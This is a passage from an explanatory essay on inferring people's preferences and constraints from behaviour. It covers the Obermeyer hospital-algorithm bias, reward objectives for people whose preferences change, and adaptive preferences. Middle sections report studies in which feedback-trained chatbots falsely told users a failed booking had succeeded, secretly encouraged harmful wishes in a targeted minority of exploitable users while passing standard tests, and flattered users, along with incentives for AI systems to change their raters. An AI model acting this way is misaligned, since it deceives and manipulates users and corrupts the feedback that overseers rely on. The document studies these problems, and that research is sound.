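Only the first is sensible, but it is not the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every complete explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The three absurd ones contain little else, because a programmer can take the behaviour and add a line that awards a point for it. A sensible explanation must also specify the strength of each of the family's biases, which takes more information. The researchers prove that the absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible if the programming language is reasonable. They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer.

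Favouring simpler explanations of behaviour also does not distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If a program describes a person who wants to save money and mostly succeeds, a slightly modified program describes someone who wants to waste money and mostly fails. The two programs are about the same length and predict the same actions.

People nevertheless guess one another's wants every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what sensible behaviour looks like, which they call *normative assumptions*, and that nobody could learn these from observation alone. The Nairobi study's conclusion about credit depends on one such assumption, that families do not value buying on credit for its own sake. Hardly anyone would dispute this, so the theorem is no reason to distrust the study. But a developer has to build such assumptions into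 a machine, and some are more controversial, such as those needed to judge whether someone who works every weekend is ambitious or unable to stop.

### When the machine assumes the wrong choice set

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes that the machine has correct information about which actions are open to the person. If that information is wrong, the machine can infer the wrong preferences even with a correct account of how people choose.

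Suppose an analyst thinks a family is equally likely to value saving fuel or burning it. Compared with cooking on an open fire, an old charcoal stove saves one unit of fuel, a new stove saves two, and a fire of damp wood wastes one. The family can choose only between the open fire and the old stove, and it chooses the old stove. Under the noisy-choice rule with β = 1, a family that values saving fuel makes this choice with probability e/(e + 1), or 73 per cent, and a family that values burning fuel makes it with probability 27 per cent. The analyst should therefore become 73 per cent confident that the family values saving fuel. The table shows the results if the analyst assumes other choice sets.

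| Options the analyst thinks the family had | Confidence that the family values saving fuel |
|---|---|
| Old stove, open fire (correct) | 73% |
| Old stove, open fire, damp wood | 88% |
| Old stove, open fire, new stove | 50% |
| Old stove, new stove | 27% |

Wrongly adding damp wood to the list of options does no harm here, because the family just seems to have rejected another wasteful option. If the analyst wrongly adds the new stove, they can learn nothing from the family's choice. If they also forget the open fire, the old stove becomes the most wasteful option on the list, and they conclude that the family probably likes burning fuel.

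Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes in grid-world simulations, where a robot learned from a simulated person's routes around lava. They ran 24 trials for each type of mistake, and the median loss was zero points for every type. The average loss was 0.23 points when the robot assumed the person had all the real options plus a better one that the person did not have. The average rose to 2.06 when the robot also left out some of the real options, and the largest loss was 24.7. In such cases, the person's route can be the worst of the options the robot considers, so the robot learns the reverse of what the person wants.

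They also proved that some mistakes cancel out on average. This happens if the person would choose the same thing from either set and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other. A mistake in one direction then hurts as much as the opposite mistake helps.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few. This protects against the worst reversals, as the third and fourth rows of the table show. But the advice is doubtful for poor households, because it includes assuming that everyone could have bought the new stove. In practice, mistakes about poverty are also unlikely to cancel out, since a well-off analyst will more often overestimate than underestimate what people can afford.

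If a person does something outside the set of options the robot assumed they had, the robot can tell that the set is wrong. But if the set includes an option the person never had, their choices won't reveal the mistake in this way, so the researchers also propose that the robot check its assumptions with the person.

### Inferring limits from demonstrations

Some computer scientists try to infer people's limits from their behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work. In a typical method, the computer first finds the best route to a goal as if nothing were forbidden, and compares it with the route an expert took. If the expert avoided a region that the computer's route crosses, the computer marks that region as forbidden and plans again. It repeats this until its route matches the expert's.

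The method works because the expert's goal is specified in advance. If the expert is known to want the shortest route, a detour is evidence of an obstacle. If the expert might also enjoy the view, the detour could reflect either an obstacle or that preference. Most of these methods therefore take the reward function as given and infer the constraints, while ordinary inverse reinforcement learning takes the available actions as given and infers the reward function.

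The mathematics shows why the halves are so hard to separate. Suppose a person maximises a reward r while keeping a total cost c, such as a month's spending, within a limit. Under fairly general conditions, this person behaves like someone who has no limit and maximises

r − λc

where λ is how much reward one more unit of the limit would bring. A tight budget therefore looks exactly like a dislike of spending. When a lender offers the family a loan, λ falls and the family buys more, but r has not changed.

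The difference between a constraint and a dislike shows when circumstances change. Suppose a family could borrow from a moneylender, which would be worth 10 to it, or from a cousin, which is worth 9, and always chooses the cousin. This could be because its religion forbids paying interest, or because it dislikes the moneylender enough to lower the value of his loans by 1.5, to 8.5. If the cousin then has less to lend, so that borrowing from him is worth only 8, a family that cannot pay interest will still go to him, but one with only the dislike will switch to the moneylender. Liu and colleagues use the same arithmetic, with routes instead of loans, to explain why a machine that learns a penalty may behave differently in a new setting from one that learns a prohibition.

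Even when the reward is known, many sets of limits fit the same behaviour. A computer could explain any route perfectly by treating every other route as forbidden. Researchers usually choose the smallest set of limits that explains the expert's detours. This is sensible, but it misses every limit on things the expert did not want at the time. For example, if a family has never tried to borrow, its choices don't show whether a bank would refuse it a loan.

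The survey also covers methods that infer rewards and constraints together, and others that learn from several agents who share the same constraints. If people who want very different things all stop at the same point, a shared constraint is a more likely explanation than a shared dislike. It is still not certain, because neighbours often share tastes as well as constraints.

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on problems where they know the right answer. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses artificial agents as the experts, trained to obey constraints that the researchers designed. This is a fair way to compare algorithms, but the researchers also wrote the reward that the agents pursue, and nobody can supply the true reward function of a real household.

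### Evidence that separates the two

The most reliable evidence comes from relaxing a constraint for randomly chosen people and seeing who changes their choice. The loan in Nairobi did this, and BRAC's gifts of cows in Bangladesh worked similarly. An online shop or a personal assistant could do the same on a small scale by offering randomly chosen users a free trial or payment in instalments. But many constraints can't be relaxed this way. A developer can't change the law for half of its users, cure their illnesses, or persuade their relatives to let them take a job.

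Observing the same people repeatedly is easier, and works if their circumstances change and somebody records the changes. In Bamako, three weeks were enough to detect the influence of cash on people's choices, but not to measure any one person's patience. Dean and Sautmann think that would also require data on wealth, consumption and how much the person needed money at the time. Repeated observation doesn't help when a constraint never loosens. A household that can't afford a stove in any month of the year will refuse one every month, and limits that build up over time may take years to change.

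The easiest method is to ask people. In a pilot study, Berkouwer and Dean asked 153 people why they had not bought the stove. The answers were overwhelmingly about affordability. Nobody mentioned its appearance or worried that food would taste worse, and only four people said they were unsure how to use it. These answers agree with the later results from the loan. But "I can't afford it" is also a polite way to refuse, and people can't report a constraint they haven't noticed, as with the shopper who never saw the cheaper peanuts.

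Asking becomes more useful when an experiment checks the answers. Suppose the analyst asks the 85 households that could not pay whether they would buy the stove with a three-month loan, and 51 say yes. The analyst then offers a real loan to 20 of the 85, chosen at random. Nine of the 12 who had said yes buy the stove, and none of the 8 who had said no do. If the same share of all 51 would buy, that adds about 38 buyers to the original 10, for 48 in the whole town. The pairwise gap is then −0.08, close to indifference, instead of the +0.69 that came from assuming the 85 were like the 15. With only 20 loans, this estimate is rough. But unlike sales records, the answers and the trial together let the analyst distinguish the 39 remaining households that said yes, most of which probably want the stove, from the 26 that said no.

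## Errors from modelling a changing person as fixed

A shop that mistakes its customers' shortage of cash for a lack of interest will sell fewer stoves than it could. If a hospital makes the same mistake about its patients, sick people can miss treatment. An AI system can also do harm if it treats a passing state of mind as permanent, or if it is rewarded for changing the person who judges it.

### Spending as a measure of need

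Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to pick out the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product.

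The records covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical spending in the next. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The software predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients, since those with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But Black patients were sicker at the same score, averaging 4.8 active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year.

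All of these patients had insurance, so the gap must have other causes. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poor transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination. These constraints reduce spending by making care harder to get, but the software treated lower spending as a sign of better health.

To estimate how many Black patients the hospital was missing, the researchers ran a simulation. They repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient just above the 97th-percentile cutoff with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

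The simulation used illnesses already in the records, whereas working software has to predict them. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data and changed only what each one predicted.

| What the algorithm predicts | Black patients in its top 3% | Share of all spending in its top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
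| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Spending on emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients and identified more of the illness. Even this measure may understate need, because patients who rarely see a doctor will have fewer recorded diagnoses.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, one measure of the bias fell by 84 per cent.

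As in the kiln example, extra information could improve the software's predictions but worsen its decisions. If its inputs included each patient's distance from a clinic, it would rank distant patients even lower. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the hospital case to study how the choice of inputs affects who gets selected. A more direct remedy is to look for a better measure of need, which may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method for comparing possible measures and tests it on this case with 1,024 patient records.

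### When decisions deepen the limits behind them

Decisions based on spending can also change next year's spending. Suppose Ana and Rosa are equally ill, and each needs 10,000 dollars of care a year. Ana lives near the hospital and gets 8,000 dollars of that care, while Rosa lives far away and gets 6,000. The hospital enrols anyone whose care cost at least 7,000 dollars in the previous year, so it enrols Ana but not Rosa.

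Each year, a nurse arranges extra appointments that raise the share of needed care Ana receives by five percentage points. The clinic has no spare appointments, so it takes them from patients outside the programme, and Rosa's share falls by five points. After four years, Ana gets all the care she needs and Rosa gets 40 per cent of hers. The gap in their recorded spending has grown from 2,000 to 6,000 dollars, although they are still equally ill.

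A developer who retrained the software on these records would find stronger evidence that Rosa needs little care. The software's predictions could be accurate every year because its own decisions would help make them true. Rosa's untreated illness might also stop her working and leave her less able to pay for transport, just as the farming family could plough less land after selling its ox to pay the doctor.

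Parts of this loop exist in the real case. The software used the previous year's claims, and programmes of this kind tend to increase spending on primary care and help at home. *A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* warns that unequal access distorts medical data, and that policies based on models of that data can worsen the inequality. But Obermeyer and colleagues did not follow patients through repeated rounds of selection. Patients in the programme made up only 1.3 per cent of their sample, so any loop was probably weak in that hospital. The loop would matter more where an algorithm controls a larger share of people's care, credit or work.

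### A person whose judgement can change

The hospital's software could change Rosa's access to care, but nobody asked her to score it. Chatbots and recommender systems, by contrast, often learn from the same people they affect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation mathematically.

They start from the *Markov decision process*, the standard description of a system that acts step by step. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′, and one reward function R. A *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* also includes the state of the person who judges the system, written θ. This covers anything that affects the person's judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function Rθ, and the transition function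 becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so an action can change both the world and the person who evaluates it. In the paperclip game, by contrast, θ stays the same from start to finish.

In the main example, an AI system can either show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his original state. Bob scores the two actions as follows.

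| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | +10 | −100 |
| Bob's preferences as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

The two rows recommend opposite actions, so a designer has to decide which of Bob's preferences should score each step.

### Holding people to their first answer

One choice is to score every step by Bob's initial preferences, which Carroll and colleagues call the *initial reward* objective. Developers often train AI systems in a similar way, fitting a reward model once and then training against it. If Bob starts with his original preferences, three steps of doing nothing score 30 and three steps of conspiracy theories score −300, so the system leaves him alone.

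The same rule works badly if the system first meets Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist. Three steps of conspiracy theories score 300, and three steps of doing nothing score −300. If something else changes Bob's mind in the meantime, the system scores highest by converting him back. It counts this as +100, although Bob would now score it at −100. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*.

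In a less dramatic example, the developers of a therapy chatbot learn what a user called Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. In training, they then reward the chatbot for encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would soon have begun to question them.

Asking people about their preferences again corrects this error if they have been free to change in the meantime. It may fail after lock-in, because if a system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants more of the same.

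Acting on someone's initial preferences can still change the person. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it would make him unhappy. An assistant that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry. He comes to hate it and scores each further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

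A person may also want an assistant to keep to an earlier preference. For example, Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant complies, it may be respecting a real change of mind or giving in to the temptation Alice wanted help resisting.

### Why adding up momentary rewards favours changing Bob

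A designer could instead score each step by the preferences Bob has at that moment, which Carroll and colleagues call the *real-time reward* objective. This seems respectful, because the person living through each moment judges it. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

Suppose Bob starts with his original preferences and the system plans over H steps. Doing nothing earns 10 points per step, or 10H in total. If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step, it loses 100 points on the first step, because he still has his original preferences when he judges it. It gains 100 points on each later step, so the total is −100 + 100(H − 1).

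| Steps planned | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the system does better by changing Bob. It has an *influence incentive*, a reward that an AI system gains by changing the person who evaluates it. Carroll and colleagues define an objective as creating an influence incentive if every best plan makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing.

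The result does not depend on the exact numbers. If Bob's original self scored the first exposure at −1,000, changing him would still be the better plan for horizons of thirteen steps or more. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for irreversible changes. If a person's long-run average score after a change is higher than any plan could achieve without it, changing the person is the best plan over a long enough horizon.

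A critic might say that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad for Bob, his original self should set the penalty high enough to outweigh all the later rewards. Carroll and colleagues reply that the later Bob could raise his scores in response, and the two could keep countering each other forever. Adding their scores also assumes that a point means the same to both, which nobody knows how to check.

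Adding θ to the state, as Becker and Murphy did with past smoking, does not remove the system's incentive to change Bob. If the system scores each step using Bob's current θ, it is optimizing the real-time objective again and still gains by changing him.

Making the system plan only one step ahead would protect Bob but could harm other users. Such a system will choose clickbait, for example, because it gets an immediate click, even though it makes users trust later recommendations less. A system that plans further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

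Even a single step can create an incentive to influence raters, because they judge a reply after reading it. If Bob changes his mind while reading and then gives his score, conspiracy theories get 100 and doing nothing gets 10.

Not all influence is harmful. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers as in the conspiracy theory example for a case in which an AI trainer can nudge Diana, who is lying tired on the couch, to exercise. She dislikes the nudge beforehand but is glad of it once she is moving. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories, so the numbers alone cannot determine what the system should do. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find faults in all of them.

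### Training on feedback from simulated users

Influencing a person may be the best plan in a mathematical model, but a real training process may never find that plan. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained small language models of the time on ratings such as thumbs up and thumbs down, with other language models playing the users.

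In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

In a therapy setting, the researchers made only 2 per cent of users easy to exploit. These users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful wishes such as taking drugs. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the difference.

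These results show that training can teach a chatbot to exploit feedback, but much of what the chatbot learned did not involve influencing preferences. Lying about a ticket changes a user's beliefs, and encouraging someone who already wants drugs exploits an existing desire. In the setting closest to Bob's, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and far more users went ahead. However, the researchers had designed the simulation so that these users enjoyed the experience and gave better ratings afterwards, a set-up they describe as unrealistic.

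No real users took part, so the experiments show that an incentive can shape a chatbot's behaviour, but not how people would react. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps, but harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps, because training became unstable. They expected better training methods to make such manipulation more effective.

### Flattery that people reward

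In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined how real people react to *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users or flatter them too much. They tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. When given posts from an online forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

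The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system for eight rounds. Some talked to a flattering version and others to a less flattering one. Afterwards, those who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 9 per cent better on average, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again.

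This comes closer than the simulations to showing an incentive to influence real people, because the same replies changed users' judgement and earned higher ratings. Training on those ratings would reward the flattery along with its effect on users.

The experiment compared two AI systems, so part of the gap may exist because the less flattering one persuaded people they were in the wrong. The researchers also measured intentions straight after a single conversation. Saying one would use a system again is weak evidence of dependence, and establishing dependence would require tracking people's behaviour over months. Nor did the experiment test whether people's values had changed. Someone told they were right may be less willing to apologise because they now believe they have nothing to apologise for.

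### How far AI systems change people's views

AI systems can persuade people when persuasion is the task. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other people across 18,978 conversations, and found the AI systems more persuasive than the human experts. In another experiment, they were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

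The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from giving more information faster. Coached human experts could match an AI system limited to human speed and response length. This suggests that the AI systems worked largely by changing beliefs, which Stigler and Becker would not count as a change of taste. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

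People may also defend their opinions less when they know they are talking to an AI system. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote the replies in every conversation, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI system argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

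Outside such experiments, users choose the topic and can close the window. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned the voters to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot was instructed to argue quietly against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used the chatbot without this instruction, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind about the policy.

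| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in overall attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |

The one-point shift is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely had occasion to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy.

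Lack of exposure does not fully explain the covert chatbot's smaller effect. Among people it did argue with, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The comparison probably exaggerates the lasting difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, and some of that effect may have faded. They had earlier paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and the effect of those conversations fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations in three weeks.

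A randomised comparison like this comes close to measuring influence as defined, because it shows how similar people's views would have developed without the covert arguments. But both groups used a chatbot, so the experiment measures only the effect of the hidden instruction, not the effect of using a chatbot. It also covers only one policy and a deliberately restrained instruction. A chatbot trained to persuade might shift views more, and a flattering one could influence users even when they don't mention a particular policy.

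These results fit the argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) that the persuasive power seen in studies has not carried over to the real world. They are good evidence that a hidden instruction on one political topic has little effect over two months, but much weaker evidence about advice on health, money or relationships, where people bring a decision to an AI system and may discuss it at length.

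### Whether weak influence can still pay

An AI system can have an incentive to try to change people even if it rarely succeeds. Suppose each attempt to convert Bob has a 1 in 100 chance of working and leaves him unchanged if it fails. An attempt lowers the system's score by 110 points, because it scores −100 instead of +10. A success earns it 90 points more at every later step than doing nothing would, so the expected gain from an attempt is 0.9 points per remaining step. Trying therefore raises the expected total score whenever more than 122 steps remain.

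A training process would also have to discover this. A 1% effect is almost impossible to notice in one user's ratings but much easier to find in data from millions.

Users' reactions can weaken or strengthen the incentive to influence them. People in Velez and colleagues' covert group were slightly more likely than others to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But Cheng and colleagues' participants wanted to return to the system that took their side. Training on ratings and repeat visits is therefore currently more likely to produce AI systems that confirm people's views than ones that talk people out of them. Confirmation can still change people, since it made Cheng and colleagues' participants surer of themselves and less willing to apologise.

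Suppose an attempt to convert Bob can also drive him away for good, so that the system loses the 10 points it would have earned at each later step. If this happens in 9 per cent of attempts, the expected loss cancels the expected gain of 0.9 points per step, and trying to convert him is not worthwhile over any horizon. A developer could estimate the rates of conversion and departure by comparing randomly chosen groups of users and tracking everyone who leaves. The satisfaction scores of the remaining users would be misleading, because they would include users the system had converted but not those it had driven away.

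## Which preferences should guide an AI system when people change

Measuring how much an assistant changes its users does not determine which version of a user it should serve. Suppose Elena has had a painful hip for fifteen years. Her village clinic has never had a specialist, and she asked for one a few times before giving up. She now uses an AI health assistant to remind her to take her painkillers and tells it she needs nothing else. This year a specialist has started visiting the next town once a month.

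Fifteen years ago Elena wanted treatment, and today she says she doesn't. If she had an operation she might be glad of it afterwards, and if she knew more about operations she might want one now. An AI assistant could follow her earlier, present, later or better-informed preferences. Asking her more often or more carefully what she wants will not show which of these it should follow.

### Earlier and later selves

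Parfit argued in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) that being the same person over time consists only in physical and psychological continuity. This continuity comes in degrees, so a past commitment may bind people less the more they have changed.

In one of Parfit's examples, a young Russian who will inherit large estates plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that gives the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. If he asks in middle age, she may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the older one cannot release her from it. Alice's assistant is in a similar position when she tells it to ignore her earlier instruction and order fast food. On Parfit's view, her earlier instruction has a strong claim on her the following week and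 a weaker one ten years later. The view leaves open how much weaker, and what the assistant should follow instead.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* treats a big decision, such as whether to have children, as one that a person makes on behalf of their past, present and future selves. It proposes that the person choose by a weighted average of what these selves value. Future selves count because they live with the result, and past selves because their sacrifices put the present self where it is.

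Suppose someone values a child-free life at 6 and parenthood at 4, but would value parenthood at 9 after becoming a parent. If they stayed child-free, they would still value that life at 6. Parenthood scores higher, at 6.5 to 6, if their present and future selves count equally, but the child-free life scores higher if the present self has more than 60 per cent of the weight.

A simpler test would be whether people approve of a decision afterwards. Some defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice, use this test to decide whether a nudge is legitimate. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that a nudge can pass this test by changing the person's values. Pettigrew takes up their objection and looks to his weighted average for a better test.

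The weights determine whether the average protects people from an AI system. With the scores from the conspiracy example, converting Bob still gives a higher average over three or more steps if his self at each step counts equally, because his converted selves soon outnumber the original. If the original Bob always keeps at least 45 per cent of the weight, converting him never gives a higher average. Averaging therefore leaves the designer to decide how much weight to give a self that the system brought about. Tan and colleagues add that averaging over the moments of a life overlooks what makes them parts of one person's life.

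Following the better-informed self avoids some of these difficulties. If Elena believes that nobody can treat a hip like hers, the assistant can correct her and then see what she wants. Tan and colleagues accept this approach when people are learning facts or finding out what they enjoy. But people's values can also drift, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. In those cases the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so more information will not show which to follow.

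*Position* (2026) argues that AI systems should follow what people aspire to on reflection instead of their aggregated preferences, for example by being accurate rather than flattering. That is a reasonable standard for how the assistant should talk to Elena, but the assistant cannot work out from it whether she should have the operation.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues turned ideas like these into eight objectives that an AI system could pursue. Most add up scores over time, and they differ mainly in which of the person's preferences determine the scores.

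| Objective | Preferences that score each step | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Holds people to old preferences, or pushes them into a life they come to hate |
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards turning people into someone easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Rewards such changes even more, because earlier objections count for nothing |
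| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at that step without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve their preferences, and can still change them for the worse |
| Constrained real-time | Those the person has at that step, but the system must leave their development unchanged | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Myopic | Those the person has now, with no planning beyond the next step | Still rewards clickbait, and handles long tasks badly |
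| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have, each with a veto | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

The natural-shifts objective can fail even though it uses preferences that the system had no part in forming. Derek's ambition to be a poet would have lasted without the system, so the system still pushes him into poetry, and he still hates it.

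Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*. A plan has this property if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among such plans, the system picks one that it cannot improve for one version without making it worse for another. This permits influence, as long as no version objects. A language tutor could pass if both the beginner and the fluent speaker think the lessons worthwhile. None of the other seven objectives guarantees unambiguous desirability, so under each of them, some version of the person may wish the system had never existed.

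For Bob, the rule allows only one plan, which is to do nothing. Each time the system shows him a conspiracy theory, his original self's total falls by 110 points compared with doing nothing, so that self vetoes every plan that includes one. His converted self thinks doing nothing is terrible but can't veto it, because the rule compares every other plan with it.

This bias towards inaction protects Bob but could harm Elena. Suppose her earlier self, who asked for a specialist, would value news of the visits at 10, and her present self, who wants to be left alone, would rate it at −1. Her present self's mild annoyance is enough to stop the message. The rule treats her life without the assistant as a neutral starting point, even though nobody offered her care in that life.

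Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept this caution or make difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are somewhat reassured that people often help one another well without a theory of how to do it. The Russian and Alice both cared about how they themselves would change, but Carroll and colleagues' model can represent such a wish only indirectly.

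### Whether to discount preferences formed under deprivation

Nussbaum thinks Elena's low expectations should not reduce what others owe her. She drew up a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason, play and political participation. She thinks governments should bring everyone up to a threshold in each, whether or not people ask for it. If satisfaction were the standard, a health service could do its duty to Elena by letting her get used to the pain.

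A natural objection is that this is paternalistic. Nussbaum concedes that her list goes against many preferences, including some that women seem to have about their own lives. She answers in part that governments should provide the capability and let individuals decide whether to use it. For example, Elena must be able to see a specialist, but she may choose not to.

Sen preferred not to fix a list of capabilities, and wanted people to work out through public reasoning which ones they have reason to value. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that this does not avoid *perfectionism*, the view that some ways of living are better than others regardless of what people want. If so, a developer cannot avoid the charge of paternalism just by replacing a list with public discussion.

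Critics also argue that much of what looks like adaptation is good sense. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a mother who cannot feed her daughter and sees marriage to a financially stable man as the only way to keep the girl alive. Her decision reflects her limited options, and the paper argues that such forced trade-offs are not adaptive preferences. Elena may likewise have decided that a long bus journey to a clinic that might send her home was not worth the fare. If the assistant treats this decision as a sign of damaged judgement, it will insult her and overlook the difficulty of reaching the clinic.

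The philosopher Serene Khader tries to answer the charge of paternalism in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*. She treats oppressed people as agents who choose reasonably among the options they have, and objects to portraying women as victims of backward cultures, as she thinks Nussbaum does. She judges a preference by its effect on the person's life. It is a cause for concern only if it conflicts with a basic level of flourishing, formed in conditions that made flourishing difficult, and is likely to change in better ones. Such a preference gives outsiders a reason to talk with the person, but not to overrule them. Khader calls this approach deliberative perfectionism, because people are meant to work out together what basic flourishing requires.

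This is a clear improvement because it includes a prediction that the person can prove wrong. If Elena hears about the specialist, has a free ride to the next town and still declines, there is less reason to call her preference adaptive. But an outsider still decides whose preferences to question, and will probably start with those of poor people.

Disabled people's accounts of their own lives show the danger of dismissing preferences as adaptive. Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for *The disability paradox* (1999), and 54 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Outsiders tend to expect a much lower figure and may attribute the difference to adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes replies that people who dismiss such reports as adaptive preferences have already assumed that disability makes life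 worse, so they cannot use the supposed adaptation as evidence for that assumption.

An AI developer should take this seriously, because people with unusual bodies or little money know most about what such lives are like, and a system that discounts their contentment would discount that knowledge. But being content with a condition is different from being content with a lack of services. Someone who uses a wheelchair may have no wish to walk and still be angry that the town hall has no ramp. Elena's report that she has a good life is strong evidence about her life with a painful hip, but weaker evidence about whether she would use a specialist, because she has never had access to one.

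### Limits on how a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran do not choose one self as the authority. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, limits how a system may change a person over time. Their model tracks the world, the person's beliefs, and four layers of preference: passing wants, practical goals, identity and values. The system pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

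- It must not put the layers of preference into lasting conflict with one another.
- The person must not regret the outcome too much when looking back from the end.
- It must not move the person's preferences too far from where they would have gone under some reference policy.
- It must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate, at least where those beliefs shape preferences.
- The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it must keep their options open.

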